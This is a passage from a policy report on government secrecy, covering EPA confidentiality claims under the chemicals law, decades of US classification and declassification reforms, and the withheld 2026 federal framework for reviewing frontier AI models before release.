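The 39 percent figure is better evidence of excess than anything available for classified documents, because an outside reviewer judged thousands of claims against a legal standard and the law specified which kinds to review. It is still an imperfect error rate, because the totals don't separate claims that failed for missing paperwork from claims for information that was never secret. EPA also began counting many multi-chemical filings as several cases in August 2021, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable. The jump after June 2019 is too large to reflect a sudden change in companies' behavior, and probably has more to do with which cases EPA decided and how it decided them.

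EPA is also far behind on its reviews. It listed 17,364 cases as still under review in April 2025, more than it had decided in nearly nine years. The exact backlog is unclear because EPA's totals for decided, closed and pending cases add up to 34,871, but it says only 25,027 were subject to review. In a separate review of older claims to hide chemical identities, EPA extended its deadline by two years, to February 2026. Because of computer system problems, in 2024 it sent final decisions on only 254 of the 520 chemicals due to get them.

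The first ten-year claims began to expire in June 2026. EPA's first list covered claims made between June and August 2016, according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reports that several thousand filings will come due by the end of 2027, and that officials described themselves as "scrambling" to build the renewal system. Companies reasonably worry that they could lose a secret if a notice goes to an employee who has left, since a company that misses the deadline may get no further warning before EPA publishes the information.

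One lawsuit shows how hard it can be to get the underlying files. Environmental groups sued in March 2020, alleging that EPA was hiding too much about new chemicals. In December 2025 a judge ordered EPA to give them unredacted notices, but only under a protective order that kept the contents from the public. One manufacturer, Arkema, sued to stop the handover, arguing that the order was too broad and its safeguards too weak. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026), EPA missed the March 2026 deadline, and the court extended it to 22 May.

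### Does requiring proof reduce claims?

A change in EPA policy provides a rough test of whether companies claim confidentiality more often when they don't have to justify it upfront. Until 1982, EPA required companies to justify confidentiality claims for new chemicals at the time of filing, and about 70 percent of notices from 1979 to 1982 hid the chemical's identity. EPA then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the share had reached 92 percent.

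The timing suggests that requiring proof had held claims down, but claims also rose in substantial risk notices, even though the 1982 change applied only to new chemicals. The share of these notices with confidentiality claims was between 15 and 18 percent in 1983–1985 and reached 48 percent in 1990. Companies may have learned that nobody was checking the claims.

Trade secret claims were much rarer under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. In 1988 factories made 23 claims in more than 70,000 forms, or about 0.03 percent. That law required proof at filing and a senior official's signature, punished false claims, allowed companies to hide only the chemical's identity, and made clear to the public what was missing. Because the laws differed in so many ways, the comparison can't show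 which difference mattered. The factories were also reporting on known chemicals from a published list, whose names were much less likely to be valuable secrets than those of new products.

The most useful figure for judging the 2016 reforms would be the share of new filings that contain claims before and after the change, but EPA's review statistics don't include it. About four in ten claims made after the change failed at least in part. Few should have failed if the proof requirement had deterred most weak claims, so either many companies still claim too much or EPA now rejects claims it would once have accepted.

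## Reforms that reduced secrecy and reforms that did not

Under the 2016 chemicals law, a company must support a secrecy claim with proof, an outside reviewer checks the claim, and it eventually expires. Reformers of the classification system have tried versions of these ideas since the 1970s. Some reforms were meant to stop officials from creating unnecessary secrets, and others to release old secrets sooner. The best measure of new secrets, though a rough one, is the Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) count of original classification decisions. The measure for old secrets is the number of pages or documents released.

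Reforms plausibly reduce secrecy when someone other than the originating agency decides what stays secret, or when secrecy ends at a set deadline. The record mostly supports this for old secrets, with some large exceptions, but nobody has properly tried such reforms on new ones.

### Fewer people who can create secrets

In the early 1970s, almost 60,000 officials had original classification authority. *Rethinking Classification* reports that earlier studies blamed excessive classification partly on this number and found that many people held the authority because it was a mark of status. Agencies cut the total to under 5,400 by 1995. It was 2,362 in 2011 (Price, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President*) and 1,661 in fiscal year 2024, about 97 percent below the early 1970s level.

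The table compares the number of officials with the number of decisions. The 1987 figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1987 Report to the President*, the 1997 figures from its *1997 Report to the President* (1998), and the rest from its later reports.

| Fiscal year | Officials with original authority | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 6,721 | 2,030,770 | not shown |
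| 1997 | 4,010 | 158,788 | 6.4 million |
| 2004 | 4,007 | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
| 2016 | 2,215 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 | about 49.4 million |
| 2024 | 1,661 | no count | no count |

The number of new secrets did not follow the number of officials who could create them. In 1987 there were fewer of these officials than the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had previously recorded, yet original classification decisions rose 66 percent. Between 1997 and 2004 the number of officials barely changed, but their decisions more than doubled. In 2017 the number of officials fell 16 percent while decisions rose 49 percent.

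Agencies made 83 percent fewer original decisions in 2016 than in fiscal year 2007, for which the National Coalition for History gives a total of 233,639. Much of the drop came in 2011, when agencies reported 43 percent fewer original decisions than the year before. The number of classifiers was also falling, but greater reliance on classification guides could explain both declines. Some agencies had already told the Moynihan Commission in the 1990s that they made fewer original decisions because they relied more on guides, which lowers the count without reducing the amount of secrecy.

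The cuts also did not apply to derivative classification. Email and changes in counting explain much of the reported rise in derivative decisions, but there is no sign that having fewer original classifiers limited it.

Further cuts in the number of officials with original classification authority would probably achieve even less. At one agency that ISOO inspected in 2024, several of these officials had not classified or declassified anything in over a decade, and the agency had no classification guide. Taking away their authority would be sensible, but it wouldn't remove any secrets.

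### Yearly reviews of special programmes

Even a person with a Top Secret clearance, the highest of the three classification levels, needs separate approval to see material in an intelligence compartment or a Pentagon special access programme. *Rethinking Classification* reports that the number of compartments fell from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to roughly 300 in the mid-1990s. Pentagon-approved special access programmes fell from 200 to about 150.

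In 1994 the Pentagon created a committee to approve and end its special access programmes, and Clinton's 1995 order required every programme to be revalidated each year. A similar committee reviewed intelligence compartments. Managers therefore had to keep showing that their programmes needed special treatment. This was a kind of deadline, but the officials who enforced it worked in the same departments as the managers.

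It is hard to know how much of the decline these reviews caused. The comparison starts in the late 1980s, so some of the decline may have come with the end of the Cold War, before the committee existed. The totals also leave out subcompartments, which the commission called "SAPs within SAPs". If an agency merged ten compartments into one and kept ten subcompartments inside it, the count would fall by 90 percent without giving anyone more access. The exact number of Pentagon programmes was classified, and officials had created some that were not yet formally approved.

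The reviewers examined each programme's cost, schedule and performance carefully, but didn't always examine its security rules. Some people told the commission that the Pentagon's committee was too senior to know whether those rules made sense.

Satellite imagery is a better example of a gain. Agencies had kept images from electro-optical satellites in a highly restricted compartment. From 1995, they produced and distributed an estimated 95 percent of these images at the Secret level, where many more military personnel could use them. The images were still classified, so the public had no access to them.

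It is unclear whether the number of compartments stayed low. ISOO's fiscal 2024 report gives no count of them, and in 2022 National Security Council staff set out to overhaul special access programmes, among other things.

### Reviewing the classification guides

A mistake in a classification guide can spread to thousands of documents, so correcting the guide should be an efficient reform. The Energy Department tried this in the 1990s, when it spent thirteen months on the first review of its classification policies. Leading nuclear scientists and historians worked on the review with agency representatives. Their draft recommended that the department stop classifying information on several topics.

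The review mattered because much nuclear information is "born classified", meaning that anything within the Atomic Energy Act's definition is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding that its release would do harm. But the department had not completed the review when the Moynihan Commission reported, so the draft shows what a panel with outside members would release but isn't evidence that the department released it. At least one proposal, to abolish the Formerly Restricted Data category, failed. The draft and three earlier studies, all commissioned by the department, had recommended this change, but it required action by Congress. The category still existed in 2012, when the Public Interest Declassification Board complained about it.

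President Obama's 2009 order extended the idea to the whole government. Agencies began the first general review of their guides in fiscal year 2011 and had until June 2012 to finish it. The 43 percent fall in original decisions came in 2011, before the review was over, so the review can't fully explain it. The review may have contributed to the lower totals that followed.

The second review, in 2017, has clearer results: according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), 21 agencies reviewed 2,865 classification guides, cancelled 221, consolidated 533 and wrote 14 new ones. Having fewer guides should reduce contradictions between them, but merging guides doesn't make anything in them less secret, and original classification decisions rose by half that year. ISOO thought future reviews should require people to challenge the classifications themselves much more extensively.

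In the 2017 review, agencies answered questions set by ISOO. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which had 73 active guides, reported that its central policy office coordinated all of them with technical experts and that trained original classifiers signed them. This is good management, but nobody outside the agency could insist on removing an item.

In an apparent gain, officials chose a secrecy term of ten years or less in 70 percent of original classification decisions in 2011. The share fell sharply within four years but recovered in 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) attributed the recovery to the cost of protecting secrets for longer.

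### The Reducing Over-Classification Act

Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 after the 9/11 Commission's findings on information sharing. The act let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses, and it required the inspectors general of agencies with original classification authority to evaluate classification once by September 2013 and again by September 2016. It didn't narrow the standard for secrecy or give anyone outside an agency the power to overrule a classifier.

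The inspectors general found problems mainly with how agencies applied the rules. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general saw no sign of widespread misclassification in a small sample of documents, but found that officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had adopted the required policies but didn't always follow them, and that some documents were overclassified.

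ISOO's checks found almost as many marking errors per document after the act as before it. In 2009 it found 115 errors per 100 documents at 15 agencies. In 2017, when the act and compulsory training for derivative classifiers had been in place for seven years, it found 112 per 100 at ten agencies. Most of those ten had known or suspected weaknesses in marking, so the true trend may be somewhat better, but these figures are poor evidence of improvement.

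In the 2017 check, ISOO's reviewers also judged 40 of 1,006 documents, or 4 percent, to be overclassified. This is a rare direct measure of overclassification, and it is close to the 3.2 percent that ISOO called unnecessary or questionable in 1992. Neither sample represents the whole government, and ISOO tested the documents only against the existing rules both times. Still, the similar figures give no reason to think the problem shrank.

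Even rules that agencies accepted didn't always change what people did. Obama's order required derivative classifiers to identify themselves, as the Moynihan Commission had wanted. In 2017 agencies checked 105,892 of their own documents and found that 74 percent met this requirement, down from 77 percent a year earlier. ISOO returned to six agencies at least two years after inspecting them and found that they had addressed an average of 39 percent of its findings. None had addressed all of them.

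### Automatic declassification

President Clinton's 1995 order made a larger change to how old secrets were handled. Until then, historical records usually stayed classified if an agency did nothing. Under the order, historically valuable records more than 25 years old would be declassified automatically in April 2000. To keep particular information classified, an agency head had to show that it fell within a narrow exemption, which an interagency panel could reject. The Information Security Oversight Office said that agencies now had to spend money to keep old secrets rather than to release them.

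| Fiscal year | Pages declassified under the main review programmes |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1994, yearly average | 12.6 million |
| 1996 | 196 million |
| 1997 | 204 million |
| 2004 | 28.4 million |
| 2007 | 37.2 million |
| 2016 | 43.9 million |
| 2017 | 46.0 million |

In the first two years of the new system, agencies declassified 56 percent more pages than in the previous sixteen years combined. No other reform has had such a large measured effect. Annual totals later fell by more than three-quarters, partly because the early releases came from a backlog that had built up over half a century. Even so, the annual totals from 2004 to 2017 were two to four times the average before the new system.

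The deadline accounts for only part of the declassification. The government had already declassified about 69 million pages in fiscal year 1995, before the new order took effect, and 45 million of those came from a single presidential order that opened records at the National Archives. The Archives also did an unusually large share of the work in 1996 and 1997. Some large agencies were slow to start, and several refused to release anything until multiple reviewers had read it line by line. A few of the agencies that spent the most had released relatively little.

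#### Exemptions

Agencies could ask the President to exempt whole series of files full of sensitive information. When ISOO reviewed these requests in 1997 and 1998, with help from staff at the Archives and the National Security Council, six agencies withdrew theirs. The other ten narrowed their requests and set fixed dates for reviewing the remaining files. This supports the hypothesis about outside deciders, since the agencies asked for much less once they had to justify their requests to someone else.

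Two decades later the appeals panel reviewed 23 agencies' declassification guides, which list the old information each agency may keep secret. Reviewers now had to use the specific exemptions the panel had approved and still consider whether release would do damage. The panel also significantly narrowed the Pentagon's power to withhold information on foreign relations grounds. It insisted on changes before approving the guides, and had approved all 23 by August 2019. More than 300 declassification staff received training on them that October. The available figures don't show whether these changes led agencies to release more pages.

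#### Delays

Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush postponed the April 2000 deadline, eventually to the end of 2006. Agencies had discovered that many old documents contained information belonging to several agencies, and each agency wanted to review its own part.

Automatic declassification also involves much more human review than its name suggests. In 2017, reviewers kept classified nearly half of the pages they examined under the 25-year rule. Many agencies use pass-fail review, in which one sensitive passage can keep an entire document secret. Exempted records are reviewed again at 50 years, and the Information Security Oversight Office has no reliable estimate of how many are awaiting that review.

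With a shorter deadline for releasing records, agencies could end up releasing fewer pages for the same money. ISOO observed in its 1997 report that when records are released at 25 years instead of later, more of them need review and more qualify for exemption. Agencies can then release fewer in bulk, and the cost goes up.

Declassified pages can also remain unavailable for years. By 1997 agencies were declassifying records faster than they could prepare them for public use, and the National Declassification Center later had to clear a backlog of about 400 million pages.

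The new system also did not reduce the number of new secrets at first. Original classification decisions rose by about half in 1997. ISOO thought this was probably due to changes in how agencies collected the numbers, but it also worried that the push to declassify, while staff numbers were falling, was drawing attention away from what agencies were classifying.

### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also approves exemptions, has heard appeals from the public since 1996. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. The CIA takes part when its own information is involved. The panel decides by majority vote, so it can rule against an agency, whose head then has 60 days to appeal to the President.

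Agencies often lose before the federal panel that hears appeals of their refusals to declassify documents. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) reports that from 1996 to 2019 the panel released 32 percent of 3,168 documents in full and 43 percent in part, and upheld the agency completely on 25 percent. Agencies also lost more often over time. The panel upheld them on 36 percent of its first 1,195 documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. By subtraction, it upheld them on 19 percent of the next 1,973. The rate for single years ranged from 7 percent in 2017 to 47 percent in 2019. In fiscal year 2024, the panel upheld agencies on 7 of 33 documents.

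These percentages don't apply to secrets in general. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the appeals process. The National Archives lists the three people who received the most documents between 2015 and 2019. They account for 412 documents, and the panel released at least part of 363 (88 percent). Experienced researchers are likely to know which refusals are weak.

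Part of the panel's early success also came from a new standard. Under the previous order, information from a foreign government could stay classified forever. Under Clinton's order, agencies could keep such information classified after 25 years only if they showed that releasing it would seriously harm foreign relations. Under that standard, the panel released two letters from Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to President Kennedy about the 1962 border conflict with China. An outside panel applying the old rule might have had to keep them secret. Because the same order created the panel and tightened the standard, their effects can't be fully separated.

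#### Why its influence stayed small

The panel's first chair, Roslyn Mazer, hoped its decisions would affect many thousands of documents it never saw, because agencies would learn from the cases they lost. The order requires agencies to consider those decisions when they review other records. But Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) found it hard to tell whether the CIA and the Defense Department had changed their practices. The article blames the order's weak wording, which lets an agency "consider" a ruling and then ignore it. Its writer used the panel frequently, and so was well informed but had a stake in the issue.

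The panel is also slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and was still about 1,200 in 2024. That year it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 for administrative reasons, while 34 new ones arrived. At that net rate, it would need about fifty years to clear the backlog. One of the 14, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had a 2014 case number.

A one-year deadline for agencies lengthened the appeals panel's queue. If an agency hasn't given a final answer to a declassification request within a year, the requester can appeal directly to the panel. These cases rose from 18 percent of appeals in 2014 to 76 percent in 2017. One person filed 450 of the 577 appeals in 2017. The panel later asked people with pending appeals whether they were still interested, and nobody withdrew.

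The panel works well for individual documents but poorly for the system as a whole. More staff would help, since in 2024 agencies had the equivalent of only 23 full-time employees working on its cases, compared with 539 on FOIA requests.

### The Kennedy assassination records

The Assassination Records Review Board had more power than the appeals panel but a much narrower job. Congress created it in a 1992 law on records about the murder of President Kennedy. The President chose its five members from outside the government, and the Senate confirmed them. Agencies had to release a record unless they could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. The board could order the release of executive branch records, and only the President could overrule it.

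By the time it closed in September 1998, the board had voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had previously released only in part. Agencies agreed to release more than 33,000 others without a vote. These voluntary releases are perhaps the best evidence of the board's influence. Once agencies knew they would probably lose, they had little reason to contest every passage. The appeals panel seems never to have had this effect, perhaps because an agency that refuses a request today may not face the panel for a decade.

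Besides its independence, the board had the advantages of a single subject of enormous public interest, records that were mostly about thirty years old already, and its own staff and budget. A board responsible for everything the government classifies could not reasonably be expected to achieve the same results.

The law also set October 2017 as the final deadline for releasing everything still secret, unless the President certified that release would do identifiable harm. The deadline forced two presidents to make public decisions about the records. President Trump postponed the release of many, and President Biden postponed some of them again. Most of the remaining material came out in March 2025, more than seven years after the deadline, when Trump ordered its release.

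### Software

Agencies use marking tools to help people label the documents they create, usually by offering prepared labels and source information for an email or report. ISOO recommends these tools, and in 2017 it found that agencies with fewer marking errors used them. Those agencies also had quality controls and better internal inspections, so the tools may not be the reason they made fewer errors. A marking tool can also ensure that a label is complete without checking whether the information needs one. The Moynihan Commission described a more ambitious tool, under development at the National Reconnaissance Office, that would have taken staff through each step of the classification decision and required them to certify that the information met the criteria.

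The second kind helps reviewers with old records, and the State Department has made the most progress with it. In 2022 the department piloted an AI system to help review diplomatic cables, which had become too numerous for people to review alone. It first published records reviewed this way in late 2023. By June 2024 the system had been used on 450,000 cables, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, and the department was testing a second tool for FOIA requests.

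That is a gain in volume, but the number of cables does not measure accuracy. A useful test would measure how often the software proposed releasing something that careful reviewers would protect, and how often it proposed withholding something they would release. ISOO's account includes neither figure. Even close agreement with human reviewers would not be enough, because software that learned from cautious reviewers would probably withhold about as much as they do. It could clear a backlog sooner without changing what the department thinks should be secret.

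Other agencies are at an earlier stage or have published less. In 2025 a research laboratory told the Public Interest Declassification Board that it was testing AI models on real data to see which could help with declassification, and the CIA demonstrated several of its own tools. The board's annual report gives no error rates for the models or the tools.

### New laws and proposals since 2023

Congress has made only modest changes. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 let members of the Public Interest Declassification Board stay until a successor arrives, for up to a year after their terms expire. This should reduce vacancies, but the board can still only make recommendations.

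The Classification Reform for Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2024, went further but did not pass in that Congress. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's September 2026 proposals, recommends building on the bill with a task force to define "damage to the national security" more strictly. Harper also wants financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification in good faith.

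One of Harper's two other ideas for releasing old records is to have agencies spend a sum equal to 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification. Based on the government's 2017 estimate of $18.39 billion in classification costs, that would be about $1.8 billion, roughly twelve times what agencies reported spending on declassification in 1997, without adjusting for inflation. The money would pay for many more reviewers or better software, but they would still be applying the agencies' guidance.

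Harper's other idea, which fits the hypothesis better, is to let the National Archives decide whether to declassify records that are at least 25 years old. The Archives holds huge numbers of old records but can't declassify other agencies' information on its own authority. It has to send documents back to the agencies that wrote them, which may then refer parts to other agencies. Its track record in 1996 and 1997 suggests that it would release more than the agencies do, though they would reasonably worry that its staff might not recognise a source who was still in danger.

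The Defense Department has asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information from people who request it under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). This would weaken the rule that a "controlled unclassified" label alone is not a reason to refuse a FOIA request.

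### Does it matter who decides?

The evidence on old records fits the hypothesis fairly well, but what happens to a record when no one acts seems to matter at least as much as who decides.

| Reform | Who had the last word | What happened if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of classification guides | The agency that wrote the guide | The guide usually stayed in force |
| Appeals panel | Several agencies by majority vote, unless the President intervened | The document stayed secret |
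| Automatic declassification | The agency, within exemptions approved by others | The record lost its classification, at least in principle |
| Assassination Records Review Board | An independent board, unless the President intervened | The record came out at the final deadline |

Automatic declassification and the Kennedy assassination records law produced the largest disclosures, and they were the two reforms under which delay eventually led to release. The appeals panel is more independent than an agency's own reviewers, but an agency loses nothing while a case waits. The one-year limit on declassification requests failed for the same reason, since missing it only sent the requester to a longer queue.

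There is also serious evidence against the hypothesis. The number of original classification decisions fell by 83 percent between 2007 and 2016, while agencies kept control over classification. Greater use of classification guides may explain much of that drop, but the Federation of American Scientists thought some of it was probably real. Satellite imagery also moved out of its special compartment without a vote by outsiders. Determined leaders can evidently reduce secrecy inside their own organisations, but the changing share of short secrecy terms suggests that their successors can reverse the reduction.

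Deadlines are also weaker than they look when the people who must meet them can persuade a president to grant more time, as happened with both the 25-year rule and the Kennedy records. Even a deadline that is extended is better than none, though, because each of these led to a great deal of work before it arrived.

An outsider with the power to declassify can also release too much, or release only what suits a political purpose. In July 2026, President Trump said that Pulte, the acting intelligence director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). One former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber operations, damage foreign relationships or get people killed. The review board also had power over other agencies' secrets, but it had to apply a legal test and weigh the agencies' evidence of harm. A single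 official with broad discretion might release more pages but leave the public with a less reliable record and expose secrets the country needs to keep.

The hypothesis remains almost untested for new secrets. Outsiders have reviewed old documents and exemptions, but an agency's own officials have nearly always made the first decision to classify. The bill that followed the Moynihan Commission would have let judges review some of those decisions, but it never became law. The reforms agencies adopted for the first decision mostly changed who could make it, what training they received and how they filled in the label.

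## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier AI models, 2026

The executive branch alone also made the first major secrecy decisions in American AI oversight. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the review programme. Five months later, the government refused to release any of the records it had found about the programme.

### What the order made secret

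The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others.

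The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials select "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

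The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which it doesn't require anyone to publish. It sets no classification level or end date for the benchmarks and makes no provision for outside review or reports to Congress.

The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models, but the government soon used a stronger tool. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the developer Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of trusted partners whom the government did not name, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Companies deciding whether to join a voluntary review probably considered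 that episode.

### Who has seen the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official gave no security reason for keeping the framework private, and said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

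White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. It is unclear whether any of them left with a copy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that only a few people had seen the document and that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

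The public knows about the framework's contents only through people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two terms. While officials from several parts of the administration reviewed a model, the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework did not cover open models, which anyone can download, but The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that this might change.

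In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the President to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also feared that showing the framework only to the largest companies would entrench those companies' models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

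### From "limited resources" to national security

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already filed FOIA requests on 7 August with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched under the order in July. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it had "limited resources" for the search and would take longer than 20 days to answer.

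The group sued on 1 September and sought an injunction to speed up the release. It argued that the records would soon be out of date, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each may be reviewed under rules that outsiders can't examine. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) adds that the order classifies only the benchmarking. In the complaint, the group describes the benchmarks and thresholds as outside its request and states that it "does not seek classified information". This makes the request look modest, but gives the government an easy reply if the framework turns out to be classified.

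Two weeks later Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms GOLD EAGLE offers AI companies, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

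On 30 October, the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, describes the refusal letter and the accompanying index.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
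| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

For Exemption 1, which covers classified records, the letter states that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording doesn't match the test for any of the three classification levels, which are damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. The mismatch may just be loose drafting. But the level determines who may read a document and how they must store it, and Bot Mutiny's account of the index doesn't mention a level, a classifying official or a date of classification.

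The government's explanation for not publishing the framework changed twice in three months. In early August the White House official saw no need to broadcast it, two weeks later the reason given was a staff shortage in the cyber director's office, and by the end of October it was that release would cause grave damage to national security. Some of this has an innocent explanation. Different people were answering different questions, nobody had to name a legal ground until Protect Democracy used FOIA, and government lawyers often cite every exemption that might hold up. Even so, it is odd that the White House official did not mention the risk to national security in August.

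Bot Mutiny, writing on 6 November, found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### How a document shown to companies could be classified

Companies can hold classified documents, and defence contractors routinely do, as long as their staff have clearances, need the information for their work and store it securely. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share the results of the classified benchmarking with developers and researchers "as appropriate". So the White House could have shown a classified framework to cleared employees of each company on 4 August.

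The published accounts of the meetings give some reason to doubt that the framework is classified. None of them mentions clearances or secure rooms, and people briefed on the meetings described the contents to journalists. The day before the meetings, an official implied that the framework was unclassified, but the remark was anonymous and general, and a judge would probably give it little weight.

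It may also be that only part of the framework is classified. If one paragraph repeats the NSA's threshold, for example, the writer would have had to mark it classified. But FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the cyber director's office said it could separate nothing. It would be surprising if seven pages about a voluntary scheme contained no releasable paragraph, especially since the published executive order already outlines the scheme.

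Officials may also have classified the framework after the meetings. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document even after receiving a FOIA request for it, if the government has not officially made it public and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part in the decision or directs it. A late label may still be justified, since officials may realise the danger only when they reread the document. But the classification date would show whether they classified the framework before or after Protect Democracy requested it.

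The messages to the labs are even harder to explain. Bot Mutiny reports that the index lists almost all of them as emails, and officials are not allowed to send classified information by ordinary email. The office may have used a secure network, mishandled secrets, or classified the names later.

The other exemptions have weaknesses too. Exemption 5 mainly protects internal drafts and advice, but the White House had called the framework complete and shown it to outsiders. The government could reply that the companies saw only a draft, as Forlini described it, or that the document is a confidential presidential communication. For Exemption 3, the office relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves because it protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government.

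A federal judge could settle much of this by reading seven pages in private, but may defer to the agency instead. Nobody else is likely to review the label soon, because the interagency appeals panel has a long backlog and requesters can't appeal to it for information already the subject of a lawsuit.

### Secrecy item by item

The programme's information varies widely in sensitivity. The table lists what seem to be the best arguments on each side, alongside the reason the government has given.

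| Item | Best reason to withhold | Best reason to publish | Ground cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train models to pass, and the questions may reveal software flaws the NSA knows about | Outside experts could check whether the tests measure real danger | The order classifies the benchmarking process |
| Capability threshold | A rival state would learn what the NSA fears, and a developer could aim just below it | Developers could tell early whether a model is covered | The same clause, as Axios reads it |
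| Designation criteria | They may refer to the classified threshold | Anyone could check that officials apply one rule to every company | Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, as part of the framework |
| Trusted partners | Hackers would know who holds unreleased models, and rivals would learn who a lab's customers are | The public could look for favouritism | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Terms for companies | Details of security could help someone steal a model | Smaller developers could prepare, and Congress could judge how voluntary the scheme is | Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the framework; the index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms |
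| Legal authority | Officials need frank legal advice | People should know which law the government is acting under | Exemption 5 |

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions. A published exam for hacking skills would soon be useless, and might also serve as a guide to hacking. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the exam is any good. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same could be said of a secret test. The NSA could reduce the problem by releasing questions once it stops using them, or by letting a few cleared outsiders inspect the current ones.

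Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. Developers can't act on it unless they know roughly where it lies, but each company that learns it gives foreign intelligence services another place to look for it. The think tank IAPS noted that the order does not clarify which factors will decide whether a model is covered, or how much of this the public will learn. Officials could describe the threshold in plain terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the exact score secret. That would tell developers most of what they need to plan.

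Secrecy about the other designation criteria is much harder to justify. Journalists have already published the gist, so an adversary would learn little from the official text. Congress and developers need that text to tell whether officials have stayed within the President's instructions, because the reported definition differs from the order. The order bases the threshold on cyber capabilities. The reported test of "national security risks" could also cover a model's usefulness for designing weapons, and the reported exclusion of open models is a policy choice that the order doesn't mention.

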